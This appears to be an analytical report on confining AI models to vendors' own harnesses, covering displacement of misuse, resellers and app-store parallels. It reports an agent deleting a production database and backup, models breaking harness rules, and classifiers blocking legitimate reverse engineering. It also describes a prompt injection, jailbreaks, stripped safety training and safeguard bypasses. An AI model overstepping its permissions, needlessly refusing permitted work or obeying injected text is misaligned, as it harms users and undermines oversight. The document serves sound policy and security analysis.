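Three models were tested in both OpenClaw and their maker's harness. Both Claude models followed the rules better in Claude Code, but GPT-5.4 followed them better in OpenClaw than in Codex. Liu and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 took many more actions in Codex, which gave it more opportunities to break a rule. Gemini in OpenClaw has the highest score, although the paper's text gives the best score as 0.32. All ten scores are low, and three comparisons with mixed results don't support a general claim that first-party harnesses are safer.

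OpenClaw scored lower on safety than toolkits from Google and OpenAI in a separate comparison of ways to coordinate several agents. Users can also extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people write, so a malicious skill could mislead the agent even if OpenClaw itself had no flaws. Claude Code is similarly exposed because its plugins can contain code that runs inside the harness.

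Both third-party and vendor harnesses have published flaws. Zhu and colleagues cite researchers who used the title of a bug report to make an agent run shell commands in a copy of a workflow belonging to Cline, a third-party harness. They also found serious gaps in vendors' harnesses in their own tests. Gemini CLI limits file locations in a way users can't turn off, yet 38 of 40 attack effects got past that limit.

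Outsiders can find such gaps more easily when they can read the code. Zhu and colleagues couldn't determine whether a security feature was present, or on by default, in 53% of cases for closed-source harnesses, compared with 16% for open-source ones. These groups don't match first-party and third-party harnesses exactly, since the vendors' own Codex and Gemini CLI are open source and the third-party Cursor is closed. But confining a model to a closed harness would make the vendor's safety claims harder to check.

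#### One flaw, many users

Confining a model to one harness also concentrates risk. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on three Claude Code plans, except where a user or administrator had chosen otherwise. A mistake in auto mode would affect all the sessions that use it. For example, auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review, so an attacker who learns to exploit that rule could use the same method against any of these users. The attacker could also practice first on their own copy of Claude Code. If users were spread over ten harnesses, one method might work on only a few of those harnesses.

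The same concentration helps with repairs. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, whose miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Everyone using the updated version benefits from work that a small harness developer might not be able to afford. A single well-funded harness may therefore have fewer flaws than the average alternative, but each remaining flaw can do more damage.

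### Controls the user can't switch off

One objection to relying on harnesses is that people can, and often do, reconfigure software on their own machines. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found a Codex user at OpenAI whose settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself without restrictions. These people were all using first-party harnesses, so restricting models to those harnesses wouldn't have solved the problem.

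Enforcing the important limits outside the harness works better. An employer can run any harness in a container that can reach only approved websites, whatever the harness's settings. It can also give the agent credentials with limited permissions. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an agent in Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS and a backup stored on the same volume. If the agent's credentials hadn't allowed it to delete either, the attempt would have failed whichever harness it was using.

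Restricting an agent through its container and credentials works when someone other than the user controls the environment, such as an employer or a vendor that hosts the agent. A person who owns the computer and wants to cause harm can remove the container and supply their own credentials, so the vendor still needs controls on its server.

Limited credentials also can't prevent every harmful action, even when the user is honest. An agent whose job is to delete old customer records needs permission to delete customer records, and the database has no information about which ones the user meant. A person or a model still has to check the command before it runs.

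## Where activity goes when the official route is restricted

A vendor can stop harmful activity only if that activity passes through its own channels. If a vendor closes its API and requires everyone to use its harness, some people who were misusing the API will move to the harness, where the vendor may catch more of them. Others will go elsewhere, perhaps to a model that nobody monitors. Moving from a restricted channel to another is called displacement, and too much of it can make the restriction do more harm than good.

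### The break-even condition

Suppose people are carrying out 100 harmful projects through a vendor's API. Let *a* be the chance that someone catches and stops a project there, *h* the chance in the vendor's own harness, and *o* the chance in the outside channels people could use instead. When the vendor closes the API, a share *m* of the projects moves into the harness and the rest move outside.

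Before the closure, overseers stopped a share *a* of the projects. Afterwards they stop *h* of those in the harness and *o* of those outside, so confinement helps when

*mh* + (1 − *m*)*o* > *a*

Subtracting *o* from both sides gives *m*(*h* − *o*) > *a* − *o*. As long as the harness catches more than the outside channels do, confinement therefore helps only when

*m* > (*a* − *o*) / (*h* − *o*)

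In an invented example, the harness stops 60% of harmful projects, the API stops 40%, and outside channels stop none. The restriction then stops more projects only if *m*, the share that moves into the harness, exceeds 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. At exactly two thirds, about 67 of every 100 projects move into the harness, which stops 40 of them, the same number the API stopped before. If outside channels stop 20%, *m* only has to exceed one half.

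| Invented case | *h* | *a* | *o* | *m* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside channels stop nothing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Outside channels stop some projects | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| The harness is barely better than the API | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0 | 8/9 |
| Outside channels are as good as the API | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the harness gives only slightly better oversight than the API, confinement reduces oversight overall unless nearly everyone moves into the harness. The difference may be this small in practice, since a vendor already gets most of a session's text through its API. Without published values of *h* and *a* for the same model, the condition can't show whether any actual restriction was worthwhile.

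The same calculation applies to accidents, but *o* is probably higher for them because a developer who switches to a local model can still run it in a sandbox and has good reason to. Displacement is mainly a problem when the user intends the harm.

### Who is likely to leave

People with the most to hide are likely to have a lower *m*, because they choose a channel partly by how likely they are to be caught. Better monitoring in the harness could drive more of them away, so a vendor can't assume that *m* will stay constant as *h* rises.

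An average can hide this. Suppose 80 of the 100 projects are casual, such as trying to get a model to write a scam email, and 20 belong to careful attackers who each do ten times as much harm. When the API closes, 90% of the casual projects but only 10% of the careful ones move into the harness, for a total of 74, which is more than two thirds. If the harness stops 60% of each kind that move into it, it stops about 44 projects, up from 40.

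If a casual project causes one unit of harm and a careful one causes ten, the API was stopping 112 of 280 units. Only 92 units reach the harness, which stops about 55. A vendor that counted banned accounts would see an improvement, even though it was preventing about half as much harm as before.

However, some serious attackers will accept monitoring to get a better model. Anthropic describes disrupting a Russian-speaking espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its operators ran phishing and other work through customized Claude workflows, and stepped in mainly to adjust the Claude Code skills that drove them. They were capable and had a lot to hide, yet they used the vendor's own harness. But we can't tell from this case how many others had already left it.

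### After the January 2026 block

When Anthropic blocked third-party harnesses from using Claude subscriptions, OpenCode's users could move to Claude Code, keep OpenCode and pay for Claude through the API, or keep OpenCode and change models. OpenAI made the last option easier by letting people use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode and two other third-party harnesses, OpenHands and RooCode.

Within a week of the block, the programmer George Hotz warned that Anthropic would "convert people to other model providers". According to the blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, written later that spring, many developers did switch, but the post doesn't count them. Its best figures are for reactions to a change in March, when OpenCode removed its Claude subscription login after legal demands from Anthropic. The change drew a thumbs-down from 540 people and approval from 18. Those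 figures measure annoyance, and some of the people who objected may have stayed with Anthropic. The blogger still used Claude Code every day and kept OpenCode installed as a backup.

Users probably switched more for price than for privacy. The post estimates that a $200-a-month subscriber running agents continuously could use between $1,000 and $5,800 worth of Claude at API prices. Instead of paying that bill, someone could switch to Codex and keep the same harness and a flat monthly fee. Switching would not have helped anyone avoid monitoring, because OpenAI's servers receive the requests that OpenCode sends to OpenAI's models.

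In the break-even condition, these users moved to a channel where *o* may be about as high as *a*. Those who kept using OpenCode and paid for the Claude API were still on Anthropic's servers. The January block therefore probably did little damage to oversight by displacing users, but for the same reason it's poor evidence of what would happen if a vendor closed its API completely.

Moving between monitored vendors could make detection worse. The blogger reports that every team they talk to now uses at least two model providers. An attacker using two providers could give each one half of a harmful task, and a detector that compares a user's sessions at one provider would cover only that half. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have good monitoring and still miss the pattern unless they shared information.

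Counts of canceled subscriptions, which the companies have, would be more useful than usage rankings for measuring how many people moved after a block. OpenRouter, for example, ranks models by the number of tokens its customers use. A developer who switched from a Claude subscription to a ChatGPT subscription would not appear in that ranking. A developer who replaced a Claude subscription with metered access through OpenRouter would increase Claude's share there, even though Anthropic had made Claude more expensive for them.

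### Companies looking for a cheaper harness

Businesses also changed harnesses in 2026 for reasons unrelated to confinement. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consulting firm that had paid Cursor about $200,000 for a year of 800 licenses. At renewal, Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, and the firm bargained it down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva faced renewal prices about five times higher than the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer said he might not renew because he got "a better deal with Claude Code".

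Constantin reports that firms were moving spending to Claude Code, though they weren't required to use a first-party harness. One IT firm expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing. A vendor can apparently attract some activity to its own harness with a better price, and people who move for that reason aren't trying to avoid anything.

Other companies instead adopted open-source harnesses, which Constantin reports cut some AI coding bills by as much as 97%. A saving that large suggests that at least some of them also switched to cheaper models. If those models run on a company's own servers, no vendor can monitor them. But an ordinary employer has good reasons to monitor its own agents, so this differs from a criminal running models on private servers.

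### The blocks on reverse engineering

In autumn 2026, some people who had been using Claude Code and Codex for reverse engineering left because of a vendor's safety checks. Reverse engineering means taking a product apart to work out how it functions. With software, this often involves decompiling, which turns the code a machine runs back into something a person can read. An add-on called Reverse Engineer Anything made reverse engineering easy enough that people were installing new operating systems on their smart TVs and reviving gadgets their makers had abandoned.

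*'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) collected reports that Claude Code later began refusing to decompile programs and that OpenAI warned, restricted or banned Codex users. One person who had worked on Samsung TVs lost an OpenAI account for "cyber abuse". OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied to the complaints that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that Codex users were allowed to reverse engineer things, and that a fix was coming.

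Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had formally banned reverse engineering. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes users' trouble with it to classifiers that react to the analysis of compiled programs. If a classifier flags a request to one of the Fable models or Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, Claude Code reruns it on an older model, Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back. Some users could therefore keep working with a weaker model while Anthropic still monitored them, an option that banned Codex users did not have.

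*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to examine devices. He was buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He had recently used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank.

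Brown wanted to avoid interruptions, not to hide wrongdoing, but switching channels also left his work unmonitored. A vendor's own detection figures don't include this effect of false alarms, because a researcher who has left no longer triggers any. People like Brown may also publish tools and advice that make local models easier for everyone to use, including attackers.

It is hard to say how many people did the same. Koebler reports that people doing this work were moving away from the big companies' models, but gives no numbers, and OpenAI has not said how many accounts it restricted. Koebler also mentions that Decomp.wtf, a tool for decompiling software and games, shut down in the same period, but its creator attributed the closure to objections from others in the decompilation community.

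The blocks also limited what people could do without requiring a particular harness. A separate limit on copying video games depended more directly on the harness. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) quotes Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee, as saying that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5. They steer the model away from recreating someone else's specific game, which Anthropic considers a breach of its usage policy. Another harness supplies its own prompt, so a developer could presumably avoid the two sentences by using Opus 5.5 in OpenCode through the API. Anthropic would still receive the requests, but if it closed the API to enforce the rule, the developer might switch to a model whose maker received none of them.

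### Resellers

Some people who can't or won't use an official channel buy access from unofficial resellers, which pass their requests to a vendor's model under someone else's account. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these resellers shadow APIs and provides the most careful measurements of them. The researchers first examined code published with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 sent requests to at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for other code that used the same addresses, and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that had relied on them.

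Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Many customers were also not getting the models they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three of the services, checking their answers for patterns that identify each model. Eleven failed this identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

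Resellers complicate the value of *o*. When a reseller passes on a request honestly, it reaches the vendor's servers, where a classifier can still block it. But the vendor sees the reseller's account instead of the customer's, so it can't easily tell which requests come from the same person, and if it bans the account, the reseller may switch to another. When a reseller quietly substitutes a different model, the original vendor never sees the request, and the customer may not know about the switch. Oversight of resold access therefore falls somewhere between that of the official API and that of a local model.

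Harness restrictions didn't create this market. Zhang and colleagues had gathered their figures by December 2025, before the January block, and they attribute the demand to high prices, payment barriers and vendors' refusal to serve some countries. Most of the researchers whose papers they found worked in places such as China, where official access to these models is limited.

The grey market for Claude access in China has been very hard to shut down. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers could usually buy Claude tokens at 10% of the official price through services they call "transfer stations", even though Anthropic had begun asking selected users for a live selfie and a government document. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, which found that prices are low partly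 because operators use stolen credentials, substitute cheaper models, and collect customers' prompts and outputs to sell as training data. Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that operators also get access through free trials, stolen credit cards and other companies' unprotected customer-support bots.

Confinement might help a little here. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some sellers split one subscription among several users. This is easiest when any program can use the subscription, so tying it to Claude Code forces the seller to imitate Claude Code convincingly. Closing a model's API completely would also make stolen API keys useless for that model, though thieves could steal subscription logins instead.

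Activity that moves to another vendor can still end up at the original one. Anthropic alleges that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). One request, from a user probably connected to the Chinese military, included surveillance footage. A person who chose DeepSeek to keep their work away from an American company could have been sending it to Anthropic.

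### What attackers use

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses built to test a system's defenses that attackers have repurposed. The agency says attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

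None of these attackers needs a vendor's harness, because the framework takes its place, and several frameworks are freely available. The NCSC singled out one called Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission, and named five more. But the agency didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. This matters because a vendor has some chance of stopping an attack that runs on its model through a reseller, but none if the attack runs on a downloaded model.

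Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that attackers were using older open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refused, they could start a new session and try again. In one case, someone chose a healthcare organization in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in, without telling it how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in the organization's systems.

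Criminals' discussions give some idea of why they choose these models. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026 (summarized in Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Anyone can run them on a rented server, where no model provider checks requests, keeps logs or bans accounts. Members of some Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied, and some removed the models' safety training.

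This is the clearest sign of people choosing a channel to avoid oversight. It doesn't show that harness restrictions pushed them there, because ordinary APIs also have checks, logs and bans. Forum mentions are a loose measure of use. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed topic and grew by about three quarters, so many of these people apparently still wanted to use models with safeguards.

Some attackers steal access to the best models. Bitsight found a seller offering a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer enters the keys, a spending limit and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the usage. Anthropic reports that criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. That is a long time for an API's defenses to miss an attack, which suggests that *a* can be low when the attacker uses an honest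 customer's account.

### Sorting the moves

| Move | Main reason | Who can still watch |
|---|---|---|
| From a Claude subscription in OpenCode to a Codex subscription | Price, and keeping the same harness | OpenAI |
| From a Claude subscription in OpenCode to Claude's API | Keeping the same harness and model | Anthropic |
| From Cursor to Claude Code | Price | Anthropic, or a cloud provider |
| From Claude Code or Codex to a local model, for reverse engineering | Avoiding refusals and bans | The user |
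| From an official API to a reseller | Price, payment barriers and regional limits | The reseller, and the vendor if the request reaches it |
| From a vendor's model to an open-weight model on a rented server, for crime | Avoiding checks, logs and bans | Perhaps the server's owner |

OpenCode's users, whose moves were the most closely connected to harness restrictions, mostly went to other watched channels. Moves to unwatched channels had more to do with refusals, bans, regional limits and cost. This is mildly reassuring about restrictions on subscriptions. But closing the API completely would remove one of the watched alternatives, and no major vendor has kept a model out of its API long enough to show what people would do.

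### Weaker models and extra effort

The break-even condition assumes that a project that moves outside is just as harmful there. But the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so an attacker who leaves may be able to do less harm. In the invented case where the harness stops 60%, the API 40% and outside channels nothing, *m* has to exceed one half instead of two thirds if a project does only 80% as much harm with an outside model. If it does only 60% as much harm, confinement at least breaks even no matter how many projects move outside.

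How much the lag matters depends on the attack. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new, and an older model was good enough in Argentina. For that kind of work, an outside model may do nearly as much harm. The lag is much more valuable when a new model can do something that no open-weight model can, such as finding unknown flaws in a hardened browser. OpenAI's delays lasted less than a month, which was probably too short for open-weight models to catch up. Confining an unusually dangerous model for a short time is therefore easier to justify than confining an ordinary one permanently.

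Other companies can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Operators connected to Alibaba ran the largest such campaign that Anthropic has measured, with more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger grows if their makers release them openly. Restricting a model to its vendor's harness wouldn't necessarily prevent distillation, since the harness still has to give users the model's answers.

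Extra effort will also make some people give up, and the simple condition leaves them out. If 20 of the 100 projects end when the API closes, the harness has to stop only 20 more to match the API's original 40. About 33 projects then have to move into it, and up to 47 can escape. A vendor could easily achieve this with casual misusers. Running a good local model takes a powerful computer and some skill, and buying from an anonymous reseller means trusting a stranger with your prompts. Even services made for criminals can expose their customers. A 2026 breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold for crime, revealed the email addresses and payment data of roughly 19,000 users.

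Lower prices can offset the extra effort of using unofficial channels. One reseller in the Bitsight study charged about $0.05 per million input tokens for GLM, compared with $1.12 from the official API. The extra effort comes mostly at the start, and once someone has learned to use these channels, the outside route is both cheaper and less closely watched.

Many determined attackers have probably left already, and closing an API wouldn't change that, so the calculation should count only people who still use the API. If few of them are dangerous, confinement can do little good or harm. But at least some dangerous people remain on Anthropic's channels, since the cases it found between December 2025 and August 2026 included spies, extortionists and a political hacker. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found none of this misuse on its Fable or Mythos models. Its safeguards may have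 kept attackers away from those models, or Anthropic may have missed some attackers.

Targets can also stop attacks themselves. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If a target's defenses block the same share of attacks from every channel, the break-even value of *m* does not change, because *a* − *o* and *h* − *o* shrink by the same proportion. But defenses that block half of all attacks would still halve the damage, whether the attacker uses Claude Code or a downloaded model, and they would work without anyone knowing which.

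## Security inside and outside app stores

Phone companies have restricted where people get software for much longer than AI companies have restricted harnesses. For most of the iPhone's history, its owners could get apps only from Apple's App Store. Android phones by default install apps only from Google's store, Google Play, but owners can allow other sources. Getting an app from outside the official store is called sideloading. Many Android phones have apps from both Google Play and other sources, so researchers can compare a controlled channel with its alternatives on the same phones.

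### How unwanted apps reach phones

Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, traced how apps reached 12.2 million Android devices between June and September 2019. They used data from a security company's antivirus app, whose customers had agreed to share it. The data listed the apps on each phone and, where Android had kept the information, which other app had installed each one. For a game from Google Play, for example, the installer is the Play app. The researchers sorted these installers into 12 kinds of source.

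The researchers looked up 4.6 million of the 34.6 million app files in VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and classed a file as unwanted if at least four programs flagged it. This covers malware, such as apps that steal banking details, and lesser nuisances such as aggressive advertising. They treated every file they hadn't looked up as harmless, so their totals are probably too low. Even so, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app in the four months.

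| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's distinct files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Alternative stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Restored backups and copied phones | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Package installers | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Bloatware | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

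Package installers mostly handle files that the user opens by hand, so they are the table's closest category to sideloading from the web. Bloatware here means software from a phone maker or mobile network that installs other apps for no clear reason, probably because advertisers pay for it. The table covers the 412.6 million installs whose installer the researchers could reliably identify. They got very similar results when they included the other roughly 1.3 billion.

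Google Play had the lowest rate of unwanted files among the large sources, but it accounted for two thirds of unwanted installs because it delivered 87% of all installs. Removing every unwanted file from the other sources would have prevented only about a third of unwanted installs.

The same arithmetic applies to harnesses. If most agent work on Claude takes place in Claude Code, most of the misuse probably does too, even if Claude Code has a lower rate of misuse than OpenCode. The two large attacks that Anthropic found in Claude Code in 2025 therefore don't show that it is a riskier harness. A low rate of misuse in Claude Code also wouldn't mean that little misuse was left to find there.

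#### How much riskier were the other sources?

The last column of the table counts each distinct file once, however many people installed it. By that measure, alternative stores were about five times as risky as Google Play. The other two columns count installs, and they give a different answer. Dividing a source's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs shows how its risk compares with the average install:

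Google Play: 67.5 / 87.2 ≈ 0.77

Alternative stores: 10.4 / 5.7 ≈ 1.8

An install from an alternative store was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. For package installers, by contrast, the gap with Google Play was wider for installs than for files. Their files were four times as likely to be unwanted and their installs roughly 20 times as likely, presumably because many people installed the same few unwanted files. Some may have done so knowingly, since an unwanted app can still do something its user wants, as Kotzias and colleagues point out.

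So one dataset can support the claim that apps from outside the official store are twice as risky or 20 times as risky, depending on the source and on whether the researcher counts files or installs.

The alternative stores also differed greatly. Unwanted files made up 0.7% of all files in Amazon's store, almost the same as in Google Play, and 0.9% in the phone maker Vivo's. The share was 10.5% in Bazaar, an Iranian store, and 11.7% in Huawei's. A rule against all outside stores would exclude Amazon's along with Bazaar. Third-party harnesses may vary just as much, since OpenHands overstepped its instructions less often than the vendors' own harnesses in one of the tests described earlier.

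These figures are from 2019 and cover only phones with antivirus software, relatively few of them from China, Indonesia and some other large countries. People who use alternative stores may also take more risks in general, which would explain part of the difference.

The phones in the study ran Android, so their owners could get apps from other stores, and Google Play kept its rate low without being the only permitted store. The study is good evidence that reviewing apps helps, but it doesn't show that banning other stores would help further.

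### "Over 50 times more malware"

Google's own figures for the risk of sideloading are much higher. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, wrote that a recent analysis had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. In March 2026, *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) reported "over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources".

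Neither announcement defines malware, describes a method or gives a denominator. Without a denominator, readers cannot tell whether Google compared amounts or rates. Suppose people install a million apps from Google Play, of which 100 are malicious, and 10,000 apps from elsewhere, of which 50 are malicious. The rate outside Play is 0.5%, 50 times the 0.01% rate inside, but Play delivered twice as many malicious apps.

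The increase from 50 to 90 is also hard to interpret. Malware outside Play may have become more common, or Google may have got better at keeping it out of Play. Google may also have changed what it was counting, since the description changed from "internet-sideloaded" to "sideloaded". Google did the counting itself while arguing for a new rule that developers must register their apps under a verified identity. The figures may be right, but outsiders can't check them.

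Google used to publish a more informative measure, the share of devices with potentially harmful apps. Its security report for 2018 said scans had found such apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play. Devices with apps from elsewhere were affected eight times as often, which works out to about 0.64%. Yet Bayton's *Why you shouldn't install apps from unknown sources*, a guide to managing Android devices, cites a figure of 80 times for one point in the same year.

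Both could be right, because Google's report compares phones and Bayton's figure compares the chances of installing a harmful app from each source. Let *p* be the chance that an app from Google Play is harmful, and suppose an app from elsewhere is 80 times as likely to be. Someone with 100 apps from Play can expect 100*p* harmful ones. Someone with 90 apps from Play and ten from elsewhere can expect

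90*p* + 10 × 80*p* = 890*p*

This is about nine times as many, although the outside apps are 80 times as risky. The ratio for phones is lower because people who sideload still get most of their apps from the official store.

The gap between Google's figures and those of Kotzias and colleagues is larger. Google found harmful apps on well under 1% of phones, while the researchers found that 11.2% encountered malware, not counting milder nuisances. Google counted the apps its scans detected as harmful under its own definition. The researchers counted any app that four antivirus programs had flagged at any time in four months, including apps the user may soon have removed. Google benefits from a low number and antivirus companies from a high one, and both can choose a reasonable definition that suits them.

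The same questions would apply if an AI company claimed to see far more misuse in third-party harnesses. The company would have to say whether it counted sessions, accounts or classifier flags, and how much legitimate work each harness handled. It would also have to explain how it determined which harness was in use, since a program can falsely identify itself as Claude Code.

### What the yearly totals count

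Google and Apple both publish figures each year to show that their stores are well guarded. Google (2026) reported that in 2025 it prevented over 1.75 million apps that broke its policies from being published on Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected over 2 million of the 9.1 million app submissions it reviewed that year, or more than a fifth. According to ICT Business' *App Store Stopped $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent Transactions*, Apple also terminated 193,000 developer accounts.

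These totals show that the companies do a lot of work, but they include only what the companies caught. Measuring how well a store's review works also requires knowing how many bad apps got through. Many of the rejected apps may not have been dangerous, since an app can break a store's policies without threatening security.

Changes from year to year don't help much. The number of apps Google blocked fell by about a quarter, from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. Google says better defenses are discouraging people from submitting bad apps. That may be true, but the total would also have fallen if Google had started missing more of them. The value of suspicious transactions that Apple stopped rose from $2 billion to $2.2 billion, and Apple presents this as a success too.

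Anthropic's reports on the misuse it has disrupted have the same weakness. A vendor can test its defenses more directly by submitting harmful examples and counting how many get through, as Anthropic did when it had outsiders attack Claude Code's auto mode.

### Bad apps that passed review

On August 22, 2026, the developer Hizbartech published an app on Google Play as a game named Ball Bounce. On September 30, it changed the app's name and icon to those of Google's browser, Chrome. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Yikes* that the app had over 100,000 downloads, although some may date from when it was still called Ball Bounce. The developer had apparently also paid for the app to appear above the real Chrome in search results. According to a Reddit user who looked at it, the app contained only a chat program with canned answers. Google later removed it.

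The fake Chrome was a crude trick that Google should have been especially good at spotting, since Chrome is its own product. Google rechecks apps after publishing them, but changing the app's name and icon after the first review was enough to get the fake past those checks.

Other developers have done this on a larger scale. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for what IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* calls bait-and-switch financial fraud, in which an app looks harmless at first and later turns out to be something else. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) identified more than 1,900 adware apps from a single campaign on over 500,000 devices.

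Honest developers can also let malware in. Necro, the most widespread malware family that Kotzias and colleagues found, was on more than 680,000 devices. One app that had carried it was CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play. CamScanner's developers said the malware came from another company's advertising software that they had built into their app. Plugins and skills expose harnesses to the same risk.

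### When Fortnite left Google Play

In August 2018, Epic Games released its game Fortnite for Android on its own website instead of Google Play. Fortnite already had 125 million players on other devices. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, wanted to avoid Google's 30% fee, which he called "disproportionate to the cost of services these stores perform", according to Morris (2018).

Fortnite players on Android first downloaded a small installer, which then fetched the game. The installer saved the game file in phone storage that other apps could change, checked that the file was genuine, and then installed it. A malicious app could replace the file between the check and the installation. Google wrote in its bug report that the installer would then "proceed to install the substituted (fake) APK" (Android app file), as quoted in eWeek's *Fortnite Installer Vulnerabilities Highlight Mobile App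 Store Risks*. The substitute could be any app, with any permissions.

Google found the flaw and told Epic privately on August 15, three days after the game became available on non-Samsung phones. Epic released a fix the next day. It asked Google to wait 90 days before making the flaw public, to give players time to update, but Tom's Hardware's *Google Discovers Security Hole in Fortnite Android Installer* reports that Google declined. Google published the details on August 25. An attacker would have needed a malicious app already on the phone, and The Hacker News (2018) wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

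When Epic left Google Play, it lost the store's safer way of delivering apps. Store review had little to do with this, because the game itself was harmless and Google's reviewers would presumably have approved it. Unit 42, a team of security researchers at Palo Alto Networks, had already warned about this kind of attack, explaining that Google Play downloads apps to protected storage on the phone, while third-party stores usually use unprotected storage. Epic had to build its own replacement for Play's delivery system and made a known mistake. The maker of a third-party harness similarly has to build its own sandbox and permission checks, and could make mistakes that the vendor has already learned to avoid.

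Fortnite's absence from Play also made it easier for fake copies to reach players. Players had to find Epic's website and tell it apart from imitations. BetaNews' *Fortnite installer had a serious security flaw that Google just revealed* (2018) reports that Google showed warnings to people who searched for the game. Impostors can give a fake app the same internal name as the real one and distribute it outside Play, which doesn't accept two apps with the same name. A year after Fortnite's release, Kotzias and colleagues found apps that used the internal names of Minecraft and WhatsApp and were signed with publicly available test keys. Google Play rejects apps signed with those keys, so they must have reached the phones some other way. These findings show that impostors do imitate popular apps this way, but not how many Fortnite players downloaded a fake.

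Fortnite's players went outside Google's store because the game had moved over a fee, not because they wanted to avoid Google's review. The users who left Claude subscriptions in January 2026 also seem to have done so mainly because of price. Such moves expose ordinary people to whatever weaknesses the new channel has, even if none of them intends any harm.

Google found a serious flaw in software that it didn't distribute, and Epic fixed it within a day. Google may have looked harder because it had a commercial interest in showing that leaving Play was dangerous. A rival can be a useful inspector if it can examine the product, which is one reason to worry about confining a model to a harness whose code outsiders can't read.

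### New stores on European iPhones

Android allows a comparison of stores that exist side by side, but it doesn't show what happens when a platform that has allowed only one store has to admit others. The iPhone went through this change in the European Union (EU) in 2024, when alternative app stores opened under a new EU law, the Digital Markets Act.

Apple had argued against such a change in *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps*, predicting that more harmful apps would reach users "even if sideloading were limited to third-party app stores only". It cited the large amount of malware in existing third-party stores as proof that they don't vet apps properly. The 2019 figures support Apple's argument for stores like Bazaar but not for stores like Amazon's, so the outcome in Europe should depend a lot on who runs the new stores.

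Apple's yearly totals can't show whether its prediction came true, because they cover only what Apple stopped in its own store. A better test would compare harmful apps and fraud on European iPhones before and after 2024, with iPhones elsewhere as a control.

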